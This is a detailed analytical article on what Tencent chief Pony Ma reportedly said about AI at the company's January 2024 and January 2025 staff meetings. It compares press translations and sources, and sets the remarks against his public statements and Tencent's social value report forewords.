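# Pony Ma's remarks on AI at Tencent's employee meetings of January 2024 and January 2025

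## The two meetings and how Ma's words became public

Ma Huateng, known in English as Pony Ma, is the co-founder, chairman and chief executive of Tencent, the Chinese company that runs the messaging app WeChat and one of the world's largest video game businesses. Ma and four partners started Tencent in Shenzhen in November 1998, and its shares have traded in Hong Kong since 2004. Every winter the company holds an employee meeting, where Ma reviews each of its businesses and gives praise, complaints and instructions. The meetings are closed, but Chinese media published parts of his speeches of 29 January 2024 and 13 January 2025, each with a short passage on AI.

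Ma's remarks at these meetings are of interest partly because he seldom speaks elsewhere. In the 2024 speech, he said that for four years he had rarely appeared in public and had kept to management and products, according to *Ma Huateng* (2024), published by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

### Tencent's divisions and its AI model

Ma reviews Tencent division by division. The company has six divisions, which it calls "business groups", each with its own products and management. The Weixin Group (WXG) runs WeChat, which is called Weixin in mainland China and had more than 1.3 billion monthly users at the time of the first speech. The Interactive Entertainment Group (IEG) makes and publishes games, which then brought in over 30% of Tencent's revenue. The Cloud and Smart Industries Group (CSIG) sells cloud computing and software to other businesses, and the Technology Engineering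 Group (TEG) builds the technical foundations for the rest of the company. The Platform and Content Group (PCG) runs older businesses such as news, long-form video and the messaging service QQ, and the Corporate Development Group covers payments and advertising.

TEG was also responsible for developing Hunyuan, Tencent's own large model, which is an AI model trained on very large amounts of data and usable for many tasks. Tencent unveiled it on 7 September 2023 at a company summit in Shenzhen. Tencent said Hunyuan had over 100 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and had been trained on more than two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The Reuters report *China's Tencent debuts large language AI model, says open for enterprise use* cited 175 billion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 and 70 billion for Meta's Llama 2 of 2023. These figures measure size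 and are a poor guide to how well a model works.

Baidu and SenseTime had already shown their own models before Tencent launched Hunyuan, and at the launch Tencent's vice president Jiang Jie said China had more than 130 large language models as of that July. Tencent pitched Hunyuan mainly at businesses, which could use it through Tencent's cloud, and connected it to 50 of its own products, including its video-meeting and document software. Tencent released Yuanbao, its AI assistant app for the public, in May 2024, between the two speeches. When Ma spoke in January 2024, Hunyuan had been public for less than five months, and most people outside the company would have encountered it, if at all, as a feature in another product.

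### Two January meetings

The 2024 meeting took place on a Monday at the Shenzhen Bay Sports Center, where the singer Zhou Shen performed. Huang (2024), in *Tencent Annual Conference*, reported for Wallstreetcn that it was the first Tencent had held in person after a four-year gap. Huang wrote that Ma spoke for nearly half an hour, while *Tencent CEO Pony Ma’s Annual Conference Speech Exposed*, from Pandaily, an English-language site on Chinese technology, puts the speech at 35 minutes. The South China Morning Post's *Tencent chairman Pony Ma sets confident tone* noted at the time that his tone had softened since December 2022, when he scolded employees at a town hall for their lack of urgency about efficiency.

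Ma spoke at the employee meeting on the afternoon of 13 January 2025, along with Tencent's president Liu Chiping (Martin Lau), chief operating officer Ren Yuxin, and WeChat head Zhang Xiaolong (Allen Zhang). *Pony Ma had a prosperous year* (Huang, 2025) describes Ma as clearly more satisfied than at the two previous meetings.

The meetings are usually named after the year under review, so the Chinese press calls the January 2025 meeting the "2024 annual meeting". Pandaily's *Pony Ma Delivered A Speech at the Annual Conference* likewise calls the January 2024 meeting the "2023 annual meeting". English-language reporters mostly give a date instead. Chinese usage also varies, and *马化腾:希望元宝重现2015年微信红包时刻* (吴, 2026), in the newspaper Securities Times, calls the meeting of 26 January 2026 the "2026" staff meeting. A search for "Tencent 2024 annual meeting" can therefore turn up either speech, and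 only the date distinguishes them.

AI was a minor subject at both meetings. The accounts of the 2024 meeting are mostly about disappointing new games, a push to sell goods through live video on WeChat, caution in hiring after rounds of cost cutting, and corruption cases inside CSIG and PCG. The 2025 accounts describe Ma as happier with games and cloud, and cover at length WeChat's shops and a new feature for sending gifts to friends. In Wallstreetcn's long account of the 2024 speech, the AI passage is seven sentences, about a hundred words out of more than 1,500. Reuters put AI in its headline, which makes AI seem a larger part of the half hour than it was.

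### How the 2024 speech got out

Jiemian, a Chinese news outlet, published parts of the speech online the same day, and Reuters reported them to an international audience the next morning. The Reuters article, *Tencent chief says gaming business under threat, catching up in AI* (Ye, 2024), credited Jiemian and also cited a person with direct knowledge of the matter, who confirmed the contents but lacked permission to talk to the media. SCMP's report, published on the Monday, relied on two people who had been in the meeting and on Jiemian for some of the rest. Tencent did not respond to Reuters' request for comment and did not immediately respond to SCMP.

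This makes the 2024 speech the better attested of the two, but the confirmation is limited. Ye's source confirmed the contents of a set of excerpts, though not every word, and we don't know what Jiemian cut. SCMP's report cites its two attendees for remarks on WeChat, games and new products, but not for anything on AI. The only support for the AI passage is therefore Jiemian's text and Reuters' one anonymous source. This is decent evidence that Ma said something of the kind, but his exact wording is only weakly supported.

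Wallstreetcn's account, also from 29 January, sets out most of the speech in the first person, as though from a transcript, but names no source. It probably goes back to the same Chinese text as the quotations in Reuters. In both, Ma calls WeChat the "most robust platform", then says it is twelve years old, then asks how an old tree can put out new growth. If they do share a source, Wallstreetcn provides more of the text but no independent confirmation of it.

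Most of the other coverage derives from these few reports, but the wording changes between versions. In Reuters' translation, Ma said that rivals' new games had left Tencent "feeling having achieved nothing". Wallstreetcn's English copy has the milder "we feel like we have made little progress". Kerr (2024), working from Reuters for the trade site Game Developer, left out the reference to feeling and wrote that Ma had suggested the company "achieved nothing" in the market over the past year. Mobile World Live, a telecoms trade site, reported that Tencent was shifting from a vertical focus to a "horizontal approach" to hardware and software. This condensed account changes the meaning of Wallstreetcn's longer version, in which Ma said that Tencent should deepen its own software and game development and avoid head-on fights with other game companies and hardware makers.

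### The 2025 accounts

Reports of the 2025 speech cite no source comparable to the one Reuters had. The two fullest accounts appeared on the day of the speech, one by Huang for Wallstreetcn and the other by Hu Feijun for Securities China. Hu's account survives in English as a repost, Wallstreetcn's *Pony Ma's internal speech exposed! WeChat "blue envelope", video accounts, games* (2025). Neither reporter names a source for Ma's words, cites an attendee who confirmed them or mentions asking Tencent for comment. Hu uses only the phrase "it is reported that".

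In places the two articles agree almost word for word. Both contain the same quotation about thinking through e-commerce at "an atomic level", and both list the same Tencent products due to receive AI features, in the same order. Two people taking their own notes would be unlikely to match this closely, so both reporters probably worked from the same written text, which makes their agreement weak corroboration. The source of that text is unknown. Tencent's press office may have supplied it, or an employee may have passed it on. Ma's remarks had spread informally before. Lv (2022), in *Gaming Giant Tencent to Focus More on Short Videos, Pony Ma Says*, reported for Yicai that his December 2022 speech began to circulate on social media about a week after he gave it.

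Within days the text had become background knowledge. On 21 January the stockbroking analysts 李 and 呂 (2025), in *騰訊控股（700.HK）*, summarised the speech for their clients, group by group, without indicating a source.

Tencent does not appear to have published, confirmed or disputed a text of either speech. In November 2026, another internal talk set off a false rumour that the company would lay off half its staff. *腾讯谋变！马化腾：AI大浪已打来，不能还坐着欣赏* (证券时报 [Securities Times], 2026) traced the rumour to a metaphor about redeploying people. Three days later, Tencent did publish its own notes of that talk through its "Tencent Culture" account, which 杨 (2026) reprinted in *腾讯总办号召 AI 时代再创业，官方公布原文*.

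That episode allows a rare comparison between press quotations and Tencent's own notes. Several sentences that the Securities Times had already attributed to Ma appear in the notes with the same imagery and only small changes of wording. One case from a later year proves nothing about 2024 or 2025, but it is some reason to think that Chinese reporters' quotations from these closed events can stay close to what the company is willing to publish, even when the rumours around them are badly wrong. Some reported "internal speeches" are less credible. For example, the text that 快科技's *马化腾最新发言曝光* (2026) passed on in August 2026 had surfaced through self-published social media accounts.

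### Selection and translation

Wallstreetcn's account of the 2024 speech would take about ten to fifteen minutes to read aloud at an ordinary pace, but Ma spoke for thirty or more. Even allowing for pauses and for translation shortening the text, the account probably leaves out a good part of what he said, and editors chose what to keep.

The two articles on the 2025 speech report different remarks about AI. Huang includes Ma's hope for voice interaction in Hunyuan and a comment on how TEG should divide the work with other groups. Hu has neither, but includes Ma's optimism about what AI could do for advertising, which Huang omits. Both may well have left out other AI remarks, so a remark's absence from them doesn't show that Ma never made it. Pandaily wrote that Ma did not comment on how Hunyuan or Yuanbao was performing. That would be significant if true, but confirming it would require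 the whole speech, which Pandaily does not claim to have had.

The English copies of the Wallstreetcn articles on the investment platform Longport read like machine translation and contain several errors. The automatic summary above Hu's article attributes the speech to "Tencent CEO Jack Ma", who co-founded Tencent's rival Alibaba, though the article itself names the right person. One quoted sentence appears twice in the article, and Ma looks forward to more "blue packages" the first time and more "red packets" the second. The blue packet was the new gift feature, while the red packet was WeChat's much older way of sending cash. In the copy of the 2024 speech, Ma urges the use of "our AI hybrid models", evidently a mistranslation of Hunyuan. In Pandaily's version, he praises improvements in the games division's structure and its "Jilin Vitale Organic Agricultural", where other versions have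 "morale". Pandaily also reports that Hunyuan was trained on over twenty trillion tokens, ten times Tencent's figure.

Mistakes like these do limited harm because nobody would believe them for long or because a second source corrects them. Small differences in translation are more of a problem. In 2025 Ma said the games division had done "very well" according to Huang's article, but Hu's has "very impressive" and Pandaily's "very competitive", all presumably translations of the same Chinese phrase. The differences hardly matter in a compliment to the games division, but they matter more in Ma's remarks on AI. His reported judgements of how far Tencent trailed the leaders, and of how soon products built around AI from the start would take off, depend on the kind of small qualifying words that vary between English versions.

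## What Ma is reported to have said about AI

In January 2024 Ma told Tencent's staff that the company was finally keeping up in AI and should use Hunyuan in its existing products. He did not expect a large product built purely on AI for a year or two. In January 2025 his remarks on AI were mostly about who inside Tencent should do what.

### Keeping up with the front rank

In Wallstreetcn's text, Ma first says that AI had been a focus of the past year, both worldwide and in Tencent's industry, and then judges where Tencent stood. *三年态度大变，对于AI马化腾不想再等了* (何, 2026), a retrospective by the Chinese outlet 电厂 on Ma's speeches, quotes in Chinese the sentence about where Tencent stood. The Chinese matches the English versions clause for clause. The table shows it beside a literal translation, Reuters' version as carried by BusinessLIVE, and Wallstreetcn's English copy.

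| Chinese | Literal translation | Reuters | Wallstreetcn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 总算能跟上第一阵列 | can at last keep up with the front rank | "can finally follow the pace of the first-tier companies" | "managed to keep up with the first wave" |
| 不能算最领先 | can't count as the furthest ahead | "don't count ourselves as the most leading" | "cannot claim to be the most advanced" |
| 但是至少没有太落后 | but at least not too far behind | "at least we are not too behind" | "at least we are not too far behind" |

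总算 means "at last", with relief after some difficulty. Reuters' "finally" conveys this, while "managed to" conveys the difficulty but not the wait. Ma was conceding that Tencent had been behind for a time. Few in the hall would have disputed this, since Baidu and SenseTime had both shown models before Hunyuan came out.

第一阵列 literally means "the first row of a formation." "First-tier companies" is a natural translation, though the Chinese phrase doesn't include the word "companies." "First wave" is misleading because it suggests timing rather than rank. A reader who saw only that translation could conclude that Ma counted Tencent among the first companies to release a large model.

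The verb 跟上 can mean either drawing level with someone or keeping pace with them, and Reuters rendered it in three ways. Its headline said Tencent was "catching up", its summary of the passage said Tencent "has caught up", and its quotation said Tencent could "follow the pace". The headline and the summary are not quite consistent, because a company that is catching up is still behind. The rest of Ma's sentence suggests that he saw Tencent as part of the leading group, though somewhere towards the back. Pandaily dropped the clause about the front rank and kept the other two, which makes Ma sound more modest than he does in Chinese.

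Translation cannot settle whether Ma meant the front rank in China or in the world, because he named no AI company and gave no measure of quality. He probably meant China, since the rivals he mentions elsewhere in the published text, such as Huawei, are Chinese. A claim about the world would have been much bolder. Either way, Ma was judging his own company as its chief executive, in front of its staff. Three days later, Huang was less generous, writing that Tencent's efforts in cloud, AI and e-commerce had not brought revolutionary progress.

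### What to do with Hunyuan

In Wallstreetcn's text, Ma asks staff to bring Hunyuan into various "scenarios" according to Tencent's own needs, and to integrate AI into all of the company's products to improve efficiency. "Scenario" is Chinese business jargon for a situation where someone uses a product, such as a video meeting that needs a summary. Tencent had already connected Hunyuan to 50 of its products when the model launched, so Ma was telling staff to continue existing work.

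The reports don't specify what Ma meant by "efficiency". He may have meant saving staff time or making products work better. Tencent had been cutting costs since 2022 in the name of efficiency, so many employees would have associated the word with those cuts.

According to Reuters' summary of the instruction, Tencent was to use Hunyuan to boost efficiency "rather than to quickly turn AI into products". Wallstreetcn's text doesn't include this contrast, which is a paraphrase and may simply compress the forecast that Ma made next. A year later Ma asked Tencent's divisions to turn the model into products, which would look like a reversal to someone who relied on Reuters' paraphrase. Wallstreetcn's longer text gives more reason to see continuity, since in it Ma already wants AI in every product and is doubtful only about one kind of new product.

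The instruction also fits Ma's image of the old tree. He told the cloud division that its new shoots should grow on its own branches and not come from outside. Adding Hunyuan to WeChat or to Tencent's meeting software is an example of this. Ma also touched on AI in his comments on QQ, saying that a new channel under test might have some "intelligent agents" and that he hoped they would stand out. Summaries of his views on AI tend to miss this remark because it falls outside the AI passage.

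### The one-to-two-year forecast

In Reuters' translation, Ma felt that there would not be "a massive, AI-native application yet" within the next one or two years. An AI-native application is one built around an AI model from the start, such as a chatbot app. Meeting software that has gained automatic summaries is not AI-native, because people would still use it without the AI.

The period he named ended between January 2025 and January 2026. He phrased the forecast as a feeling, and the word "yet" in Reuters' version implies that he expected such an application eventually. Wallstreetcn's version gives the same period and a similar hedge ("I don't think") but does not include "yet".

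The two versions also differ on what Ma doubts will happen. In Reuters' version, he doubts that there will be a massive application, which sounds like a single hit product. In Wallstreetcn's, he doubts that there will be "a large-scale application of pure native AI", which sounds like widespread use. The Chinese word 应用 can mean either an app or the act of applying something, so a translator has to choose. 何's paraphrase has AI原生的大型应用, literally "large AI-native applications", which favours Reuters' reading. The choice affects how one would check the forecast, since one very popular app would refute Reuters' version, but only general use of AI-native products would refute Wallstreetcn's.

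"Massive" is vague too. ChatGPT was an AI-native application by any definition, and it already had a huge following outside China when Ma spoke, so he was presumably thinking of the Chinese market or of something on the scale of WeChat. Either way, he was making a forecast about one type of product over a short period, and he could also have believed that AI would matter a great deal.

In 何's later summary, Ma says there would be no large AI-native applications "in the short term" (短期内), which leaves out his hedge and his timeframe of one or two years. Pandaily's report on the 2024 speech omits the forecast.

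Wallstreetcn's text of the passage ends with the sentence "I see this as a great opportunity," which neither Reuters nor Pandaily includes. "This" most naturally refers to the previous sentence, about integrating AI into all of Tencent's products. On that reading, Ma was enthusiastic about what AI could do for businesses Tencent already had, but the English is too imprecise for the reading to be more than tentative.

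Ma was more emphatic about other things that day than about AI. He admitted that Tencent was late with a new party game and said the company must "go all out" on it, with every business helping. He also wanted live-video selling on WeChat "fully" developed that year. He called AI a great opportunity, but the published text contains no comparable order to commit the company's resources to it.

### January 2025: dividing the work

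The AI remarks in the two fullest accounts of the 2025 speech are mostly practical. They concern money, organisation and a list of products.

According to both accounts, Ma said Tencent would keep putting resources into "computing power reserves", meaning chips and servers secured ahead of need to train models and run them for users. He is not reported to have given an amount or a date. A week later, the brokers 李 and 呂 made this sound stronger by telling clients that TEG was *increasing* (加大) its investment in developing Hunyuan. In 何's Chinese summary, Tencent was *continuing* (持续) to invest in computing power. A client who read only the brokers' note would have expected new spending, which Ma does not announce in the press accounts.

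Huang reports that TEG, Hunyuan's developer, had restructured and would focus more on the technical foundation, and that Ma hoped other business groups would take the lead in making products. This meant that TEG would train and improve the model while WeChat, the games division and the others worked out how to use it. The division of labour was applied that same month when, according to 吴, the team behind the Yuanbao app moved from TEG to the cloud division.

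Ma hoped that every business group would "embrace the productization of large models", as both English accounts put it. Pandaily's phrase "productized landing scenarios" is a word-for-word rendering of 产品化落地场景 in 何's summary, where "landing" means putting something into practice. Ma was asking each division to find places where the model could do a job for users as part of a finished product. The word "scenarios" was already in the 2024 passage, but making the divisions responsible for finding them was new in 2025.

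Huang also reports that Ma hoped to see "end-to-end voice interaction" in Hunyuan. A conventional voice assistant uses one program to turn the user's speech into text, a language model to write a reply, and another program to read the reply aloud. Each stage adds delay, and the text given to the language model leaves out the user's tone of voice and hesitations. In an end-to-end system, a single model takes in sound and produces sound, so it can reply faster and respond to how something was said. This is the only specific technical ability that Ma is reported to have asked of Hunyuan in either year's accounts, and he is not reported to have named a product or deadline for it.

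WeChat, QQ, input methods and browsers were to launch AI agents. An input method is the software that turns keystrokes into Chinese characters, so people use it inside almost every other program. Games, the e-book app WeChat Reading and Tencent Video were to explore further uses of AI based on Hunyuan. For the agents, Huang's English copy has "AI intelligent agents" and Hu's, in Wallstreetcn's repost, has "AI intelligent entities", both presumably translations of 智能体.

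In current English, an AI agent is usually a program that carries out a task in several steps, such as finding a product and ordering it. Chinese companies have also used 智能体 (agent) for much simpler things, including chatbots set up with a particular character or purpose. It's unclear from the accounts which kind Ma meant, so they don't show that he promised an assistant in WeChat that would act on users' behalf. It's also unclear whether the list was his. In both articles it directly follows a sentence that the reporter attributes to Ma, but neither reporter attributes the list itself. 李 and 呂 then widened it from four named products to all of Tencent's departments and products, which were to launch agents one after another.

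Hu also reports that Ma said an advertisement could be content that people are interested in watching, and that he was optimistic about how much AI could improve the advertising business. Hu gives no reasons for this optimism but quotes Tencent's latest quarterly report, which had described growing benefits from AI in marketing and cloud services. In the accounts of the 2025 meeting, advertising is the only business where Ma expects a commercial gain from AI. In his other remarks on AI, he assigns work or states a hope.

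Pandaily remarks that Ma did not discuss the performance of Hunyuan and Yuanbao, and none of the other accounts contradicts this. The closest to an assessment is a sentence in Huang's account of the cloud division, which mentions AI alongside Tencent's meeting and map products and describes businesses as "surfacing", Ma's metaphor for units that were getting out of difficulty. The English is too muddled to show whether Ma thought AI had surfaced. Pandaily's version of the sentence mentions the meeting and map products but not AI.

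### From one year to the next

In both years Ma wanted AI in Tencent's existing products. The main change was in what he told staff about it. In 2024 he used part of a very short passage to assure them that Tencent was not too far behind. No account of the 2025 meeting reports him saying where Tencent ranked. He talked instead about supply and responsibility, with TEG building the base and the other divisions making the products.

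The missing ranking could mean that Ma was unhappy with Hunyuan. 吴 reports that Hunyuan went through a "deep reconstruction" later in 2025, which fits that explanation. But Ma praised much of the company that afternoon, and he may have thought that the question no longer needed an answer. The surviving text has too little detail to choose between these explanations.

Ma does not return to his forecast in the accounts of the 2025 meeting either, although the first of the one or two years he had given was almost over. By then Tencent had its own AI-native application, Yuanbao, released eight months earlier. It would have been the obvious example for defending or revising the forecast.

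TMTPost's *Tencent's Pony Ma Finally Throws Down the Gauntlet in AI Battlefield* quotes Ma as calling 2025 a big year for AI and AI the only Tencent business worth heavy spending at the time. The quotation does not appear in Huang's or Hu's account of the January 2025 meeting. It is also hard to reconcile with those accounts, which both describe Ma backing WeChat's e-commerce plans and looking forward to further growth in cloud. Without evidence that Ma said this at the meeting, it should not be counted as part of the speech, because it could make the speech look more forceful than it was.

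### Patience, a bubble and safety

In 2024, Ma forecast that large AI-native products would take time, and he didn't tell staff to race anyone to build them. But he also wanted AI in all of Tencent's products, and nothing in the reports suggests that this could wait. There is some basis for saying that he urged patience about AI, but the forecast was not a warning of a bubble.

In their accounts of the two speeches, Reuters, SCMP, Wallstreetcn, Pandaily, Huang, Hu and the brokers report no warning from Ma about an AI bubble and no remarks on AI safety or AI regulation.

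Several of Ma's other remarks could sound like a bubble warning if combined. In January 2025 he complained about hype, but he was talking about WeChat's new gift feature, which he hoped outsiders would not overpraise. He also said that slow work produces fine products, referring to an e-commerce system that WeChat might take five years or more to build. His best-known remarks about not hurrying AI come from the shareholders' meeting of May 2023. There, according to 阿思達克's *騰訊(00700.HK)馬化騰:集團埋頭研發AI但不急於完成*, he also suggested that some companies were rushing to lift their share prices. That is closer to a bubble warning than anything in the accounts of the two staff meetings. The line about Tencent's style being steady and sure (稳扎稳打), which 吴 quotes, dates from the staff meeting of January 2026.

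Out of context, Ma's 2024 remarks on safety and regulation could also be mistaken for comments on AI. In that year's speech he said that "safety is what matters, not speed", and that going faster was more dangerous, but he was discussing loans, insurance and other financial products. SCMP, citing Jiemian, reported that he told employees to stay calmer amid the government's regulatory initiatives. Wallstreetcn's account shows that he meant the regulation of internet platforms. Ma treated it as a reason for Tencent to examine itself and correct any problems it found.

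The silence in the press reports is stronger evidence on some topics than on others. A warning about an AI bubble from the head of China's most valuable internet company would have been newsworthy, so reporters who had the text would probably have included it. They had less reason to include a sentence or two on safety. Some reports left out AI altogether, including *Tencent's Pony Ma strikes confident tone at annual meeting despite multiple challenges* (Dong, 2024), on the technology site TechNode. Ma may therefore have said something about safety at either meeting without it being reported.

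In its own notes of a November 2026 talk to staff, which appear in 凤凰网科技's *腾讯28周年司庆讲话* (2026), Tencent acknowledges public worry about whether AI will be safe and commits to AI that benefits people and society, stays under human control and supports human creativity. The notes present this as the position of Tencent's top management and don't attribute it to Ma personally.

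## What Ma said about AI in public

In May 2023, eight months before he told staff that Tencent was keeping up in AI, Ma gave shareholders a reason not to hurry. Answering a question about ChatGPT and AI at their annual meeting, he said that Tencent had first seen AI as a once-in-a-decade opportunity for the internet industry, but on further thought saw it as one that "only comes every few hundred years", comparable to the industrial revolution that brought electricity. The fullest English version of this answer is in Li's *Pony Ma* (2023), for TMTPost. Li's headline shortens the phrase to "once-in-a-century", as does *China’s Big Tech bosses take different business approaches towards generative AI*, by Deng and Jiang for the SCMP. The Chinese phrase in 阿思達克's summary, 幾百年不遇, describes something one would not encounter in several hundred years.

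### The light-bulb argument

Ma then said that bringing out the light bulb a month earlier mattered little over a long period. He said the important thing was to build up the underlying algorithms, computing power and data, and above all to find practical uses. Tencent was working hard on AI, he added, but did not want to show off unfinished products.

Electricity changed the world over decades, through power grids, factories and appliances, so a month's difference at the start would hardly matter. If AI is a change of that size, launching the first chatbot gains a company little, and a weak foundation could do it great harm. This argument fails if an early lead grows. The first chatbot can attract users whose activity can help its maker improve it, so that a month's lead becomes a year's. Ma had some grounds for discounting this risk, because Tencent could offer a finished product to more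 than a billion WeChat users whenever it was ready. Goldman Sachs analysts made a similar point two years later, writing that Tencent had often caught up late and sometimes overtaken the first mover, thanks to WeChat (quoted in Fortune's *Tencent quickens AI spending after sales grew fastest since 2023*, 2025).

The argument was also convenient for Ma. Tencent didn't unveil Hunyuan until that September, and Deng and Jiang contrasted his caution with the speed of Baidu and Alibaba. Tencent had already shown similar patience on its March 2023 results call, when management called AI an opportunity to build over time, and not "a business threat that we must tackle immediately", according to He and Yang (2023) in *Tencent*.

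Ma criticised companies for hurrying. In Deng and Jiang's version, he thought many were "in too much of a rush, trying to boost their share prices", which had never been Tencent's style. He may have been more tentative. Li's translation includes the word "seemingly", and in 阿思達克's summary he criticised only some companies and mentioned the share price only as a possible motive. The remark is a plausible source for later summaries in which Ma warns of an AI bubble. But he was questioning his competitors' motives, and did not say that investors had overvalued AI or that the spending would not pay off. A few sentences earlier, he had called AI the largest opportunity in centuries.

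The evidence for these supposedly public remarks is second-hand. Li and the SCMP reporters both took Ma's words from The Paper, a Chinese news site, and 阿思達克 notes that The Paper was citing unnamed sources. His January 2024 speech to staff is arguably better attested, since Reuters found someone to confirm the published excerpts. Sources also disagree about the date of the public remarks. Li puts the meeting on Thursday, 18 May 2023, while Deng and Jiang put it on Wednesday, 17 May. Wednesday is more likely, because Tencent recorded that Martin Lau left its board on 17 May, and directors usually step down at a shareholders' meeting.

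### What investors heard in 2024 and 2025

Tencent's results announcements are much firmer evidence, although lawyers and colleagues presumably helped write them. In the *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2023*, published about two months after the first staff speech, the board wrote that Hunyuan had "developed into a top-tier foundation model" (another name for a large model). The board said Hunyuan was superior in numerical reasoning, logical inference and long conversations, but named no rival or test to support this. It added that Tencent had expanded the model from just over 100 billion parameters at launch to about a trillion, using a "Mixture of Experts" design, in which only part of the model processes any given piece of text.

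"Top-tier" is close to the "front rank" Ma had mentioned to staff, and may be the same idea translated differently. But he had qualified the claim twice when speaking to staff, and the board's sentence on Hunyuan has no similar qualification.

In his chairman's statement for Tencent's *Annual Report 2024*, signed on 19 March 2025, Ma said that "starting a few months ago" the company had reorganised its AI teams to focus on both fast product innovation and deep research on models. He said Tencent had also raised its capital expenditure on AI and was putting more into developing and marketing its AI-native products. A Tencent press release quoted Ma in the same words (Tencent, 2025).

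This supports the press accounts of the staff meeting two months earlier, which also reported a reorganisation and continued investment. The division of labour between TEG and the other business groups appears only in those accounts, and the marketing of AI-native products only in Ma's statement to investors. In that statement, Ma expected Tencent to benefit from AI through more productive advertising and longer-lived games, and over a longer period through consumer and business use of its AI services. This matches the optimism about advertising that he reportedly expressed in January. He claimed no rank for Hunyuan this time and wrote only that Tencent had "rapidly iterated" it.

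Between the staff meeting and the annual results, the Hangzhou start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's while needing far less computing power. DeepSeek's models were open-source, so others could download and run them, and Tencent built them into WeChat's search and Yuanbao. In March, Ma described this to reporters as a "dual-core technical strategy" that Tencent had adopted after "careful consideration", according to a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune. He compared it to the games business, where the titles Tencent develops itself and those it licenses from outside studios complement each other.

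The comparison makes commercial sense. Tencent controls the channels through which hundreds of millions of people reach a game or a chatbot, so it can profit from a good product whoever made it. But users can compare two models in one app directly by putting the same question to both, which they can't do with two games. The strategy also spared Ma from saying which model was better. According to press accounts, he had described Hunyuan in January as the base on which the other divisions would build, but two months later he was defending the use of a competitor's model alongside it.

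There is little record of Ma's views on AI from the shareholders' meetings of 2024 and 2025. Tencent's *Poll Results for the 2024 Annual General Meeting* (2024) confirm that he chaired the meeting of 14 May 2024, but they list votes, not his remarks. No remark from either meeting has become as well known as the one about the light bulb. GMT8 Press' *Tencent's first-quarter revenue increased by 13%* (2025) reports his results statement of 14 May 2025, in which he said that AI was already contributing substantially to advertising and long-lived games. He also described Tencent as being in a phase of strategic investment in AI.

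### Safety and social benefit

Ma's longest writing on AI's risks is in his forewords to Tencent's social value reports, which cover the company's charitable and public-interest work each year. His bluntest statement is in the 2023 foreword, which Dao Insights' *Tencent chief warns of “huge pain” ahead as AI advances* quotes. Ma wrote that AI might raise human well-being to a new stage but "could also inflict huge pain" through radical change. This worry is more about social upheaval than about people losing control of AI systems. Dao Insights observed that China's other technology leaders had been quiet about the dangers.

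Tencent published its *腾讯可持续社会价值报告2024* on 30 June 2025, according to 环球网's *AI向善成为内在驱动力 腾讯发布2024年度可持续社会价值报告* (2025). In the foreword, Ma mainly argues that a new technology usually creates value through its use and spread, not through the invention alone. His example is TCP/IP, the rules computers use to exchange data over the internet. It existed in the 1970s but, in his account, reached its potential only with the World Wide Web more than a decade later. Once people find uses for a technology, those uses prompt further invention, which leads to more uses. Ma calls this an "upward spiral" and places AI near the start of its first turn.

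He then argues that the spiral depends on public trust, so companies developing AI should put social value first and govern AI so that it stays understandable, usable, controllable and trustworthy. He says they should also watch for "deviations" (偏差), such as bubbles of short-term hype, technical showing-off that has lost touch with users, and applications that could worsen inequality. Ma does use the word "bubble" (泡沫) about AI here, in a text that Tencent published, but he uses it to describe a fault that companies can correct, not to predict a market crash. The text appeared five months after the second staff speech.

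By the time of Tencent's *腾讯可持续社会价值报告 2025*, published in 2026, Ma had a slogan, "people first, AI for good" (以人为本，AI向善), and three aims. Equality (平权) means that ordinary people should benefit from AI and help shape it. Ma writes that a society where only a thousand people can use AI will struggle to innovate, while one where 100 million or a billion use it and give feedback will keep improving. Wide access (普惠) means starting with the people who most need help, in areas such as health care, rural development and elderly care. He believes this is how AI will earn public trust.

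The remaining aim is safety, which Ma calls "invisible infrastructure". He warns that AI's risks are often hidden in bias, algorithms or misuse, and compares precautions to the guardrails on a road. He writes that Tencent has a system for responding to risks throughout development and has set red lines. He also describes the present as a window before artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He says companies and society should use that window to prepare.

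This is thin as a safety policy, since Ma doesn't say what the red lines are, who checks them or what would make Tencent hold back a model. His sentence on risk response closely follows one of the responsible-AI principles printed later in the same report, so it is better evidence of company policy than of his personal concerns. But he signed it, and it goes well beyond anything on AI safety in the press accounts of the two staff speeches.

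### The "internal speech" of August 2026

On 7 August 2026, 快科技 published a text from social media, calling it the full text of Ma's latest internal remarks. The text is a reworded and padded version of the foreword to Tencent's 2025 social value report, which was already online by 30 July. It follows the foreword almost paragraph by paragraph, with the same contrast between a thousand users and a billion, the same guardrails and the same WeChat feature for people with hearing loss.

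Ma's "I have been thinking" became "we have been thinking", which is an odd change if someone was transcribing a speech. His line about running fast but walking steadily gained the phrase 稳扎稳打 ("steady and sure"), which he had used at the staff meeting of January 2026. The best clue to the text's origin is its opening sentence, which starts like the quotation printed at the head of the foreword, then adds phrases about energising every industry and many parties solving complex social problems together. In the report, those phrases are chapter titles printed along the edge of each page. Whoever reworked the foreword, perhaps with software, had apparently copied the page and included the navigation menu as part of Ma's prose.

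快科技 also claims in its introduction that Ma calls Tencent's AI agent WorkBuddy a "super project" and attends nearly all of its core product meetings. These claims may be true, but they appear in neither the foreword nor the "full text" below the introduction. Ma may also have said something similar to staff on another occasion, though 快科技 gives no date, venue or witness. On this evidence, someone passed off Ma's published corporate foreword as a leak of his private thinking.

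### Comparing the two records

In public, Ma takes a long view of AI and gives almost no dates. He talks of centuries, of the first turn of a spiral and of a window before AGI. In his January 2024 speech to staff, however, he gave a timeframe of one to two years for his forecast about AI-native applications.

Ma's remarks to staff about haste that January largely repeated his light-bulb argument from eight months earlier. His instruction to use Hunyuan in "scenarios" also echoed what he had told shareholders about practical uses. His public tone changed more during 2025 than the reported staff remarks suggested it would. In the foreword of June 2025, he wrote that Tencent was updating Hunyuan and Yuanbao almost weekly or even daily, and that he immersed himself in the subject every day. In November 2026, The Paper reported on an internal talk in which Tencent's management again compared AI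 to electricity at the stage when people used it only for lighting, but now wanted the company to speed up.

Ma's 2024 staff speech is more candid about Tencent's rank than the public record is, because of its two qualifying clauses. The public record covers safety much more fully.

Ma may speak more frankly inside the company, which would explain the differences. Investors read "top-tier", while employees, who knew how Hunyuan compared with its rivals, heard a more modest assessment. However, Ma had little reason to think the staff meeting was private, because his December 2022 speech had already leaked.

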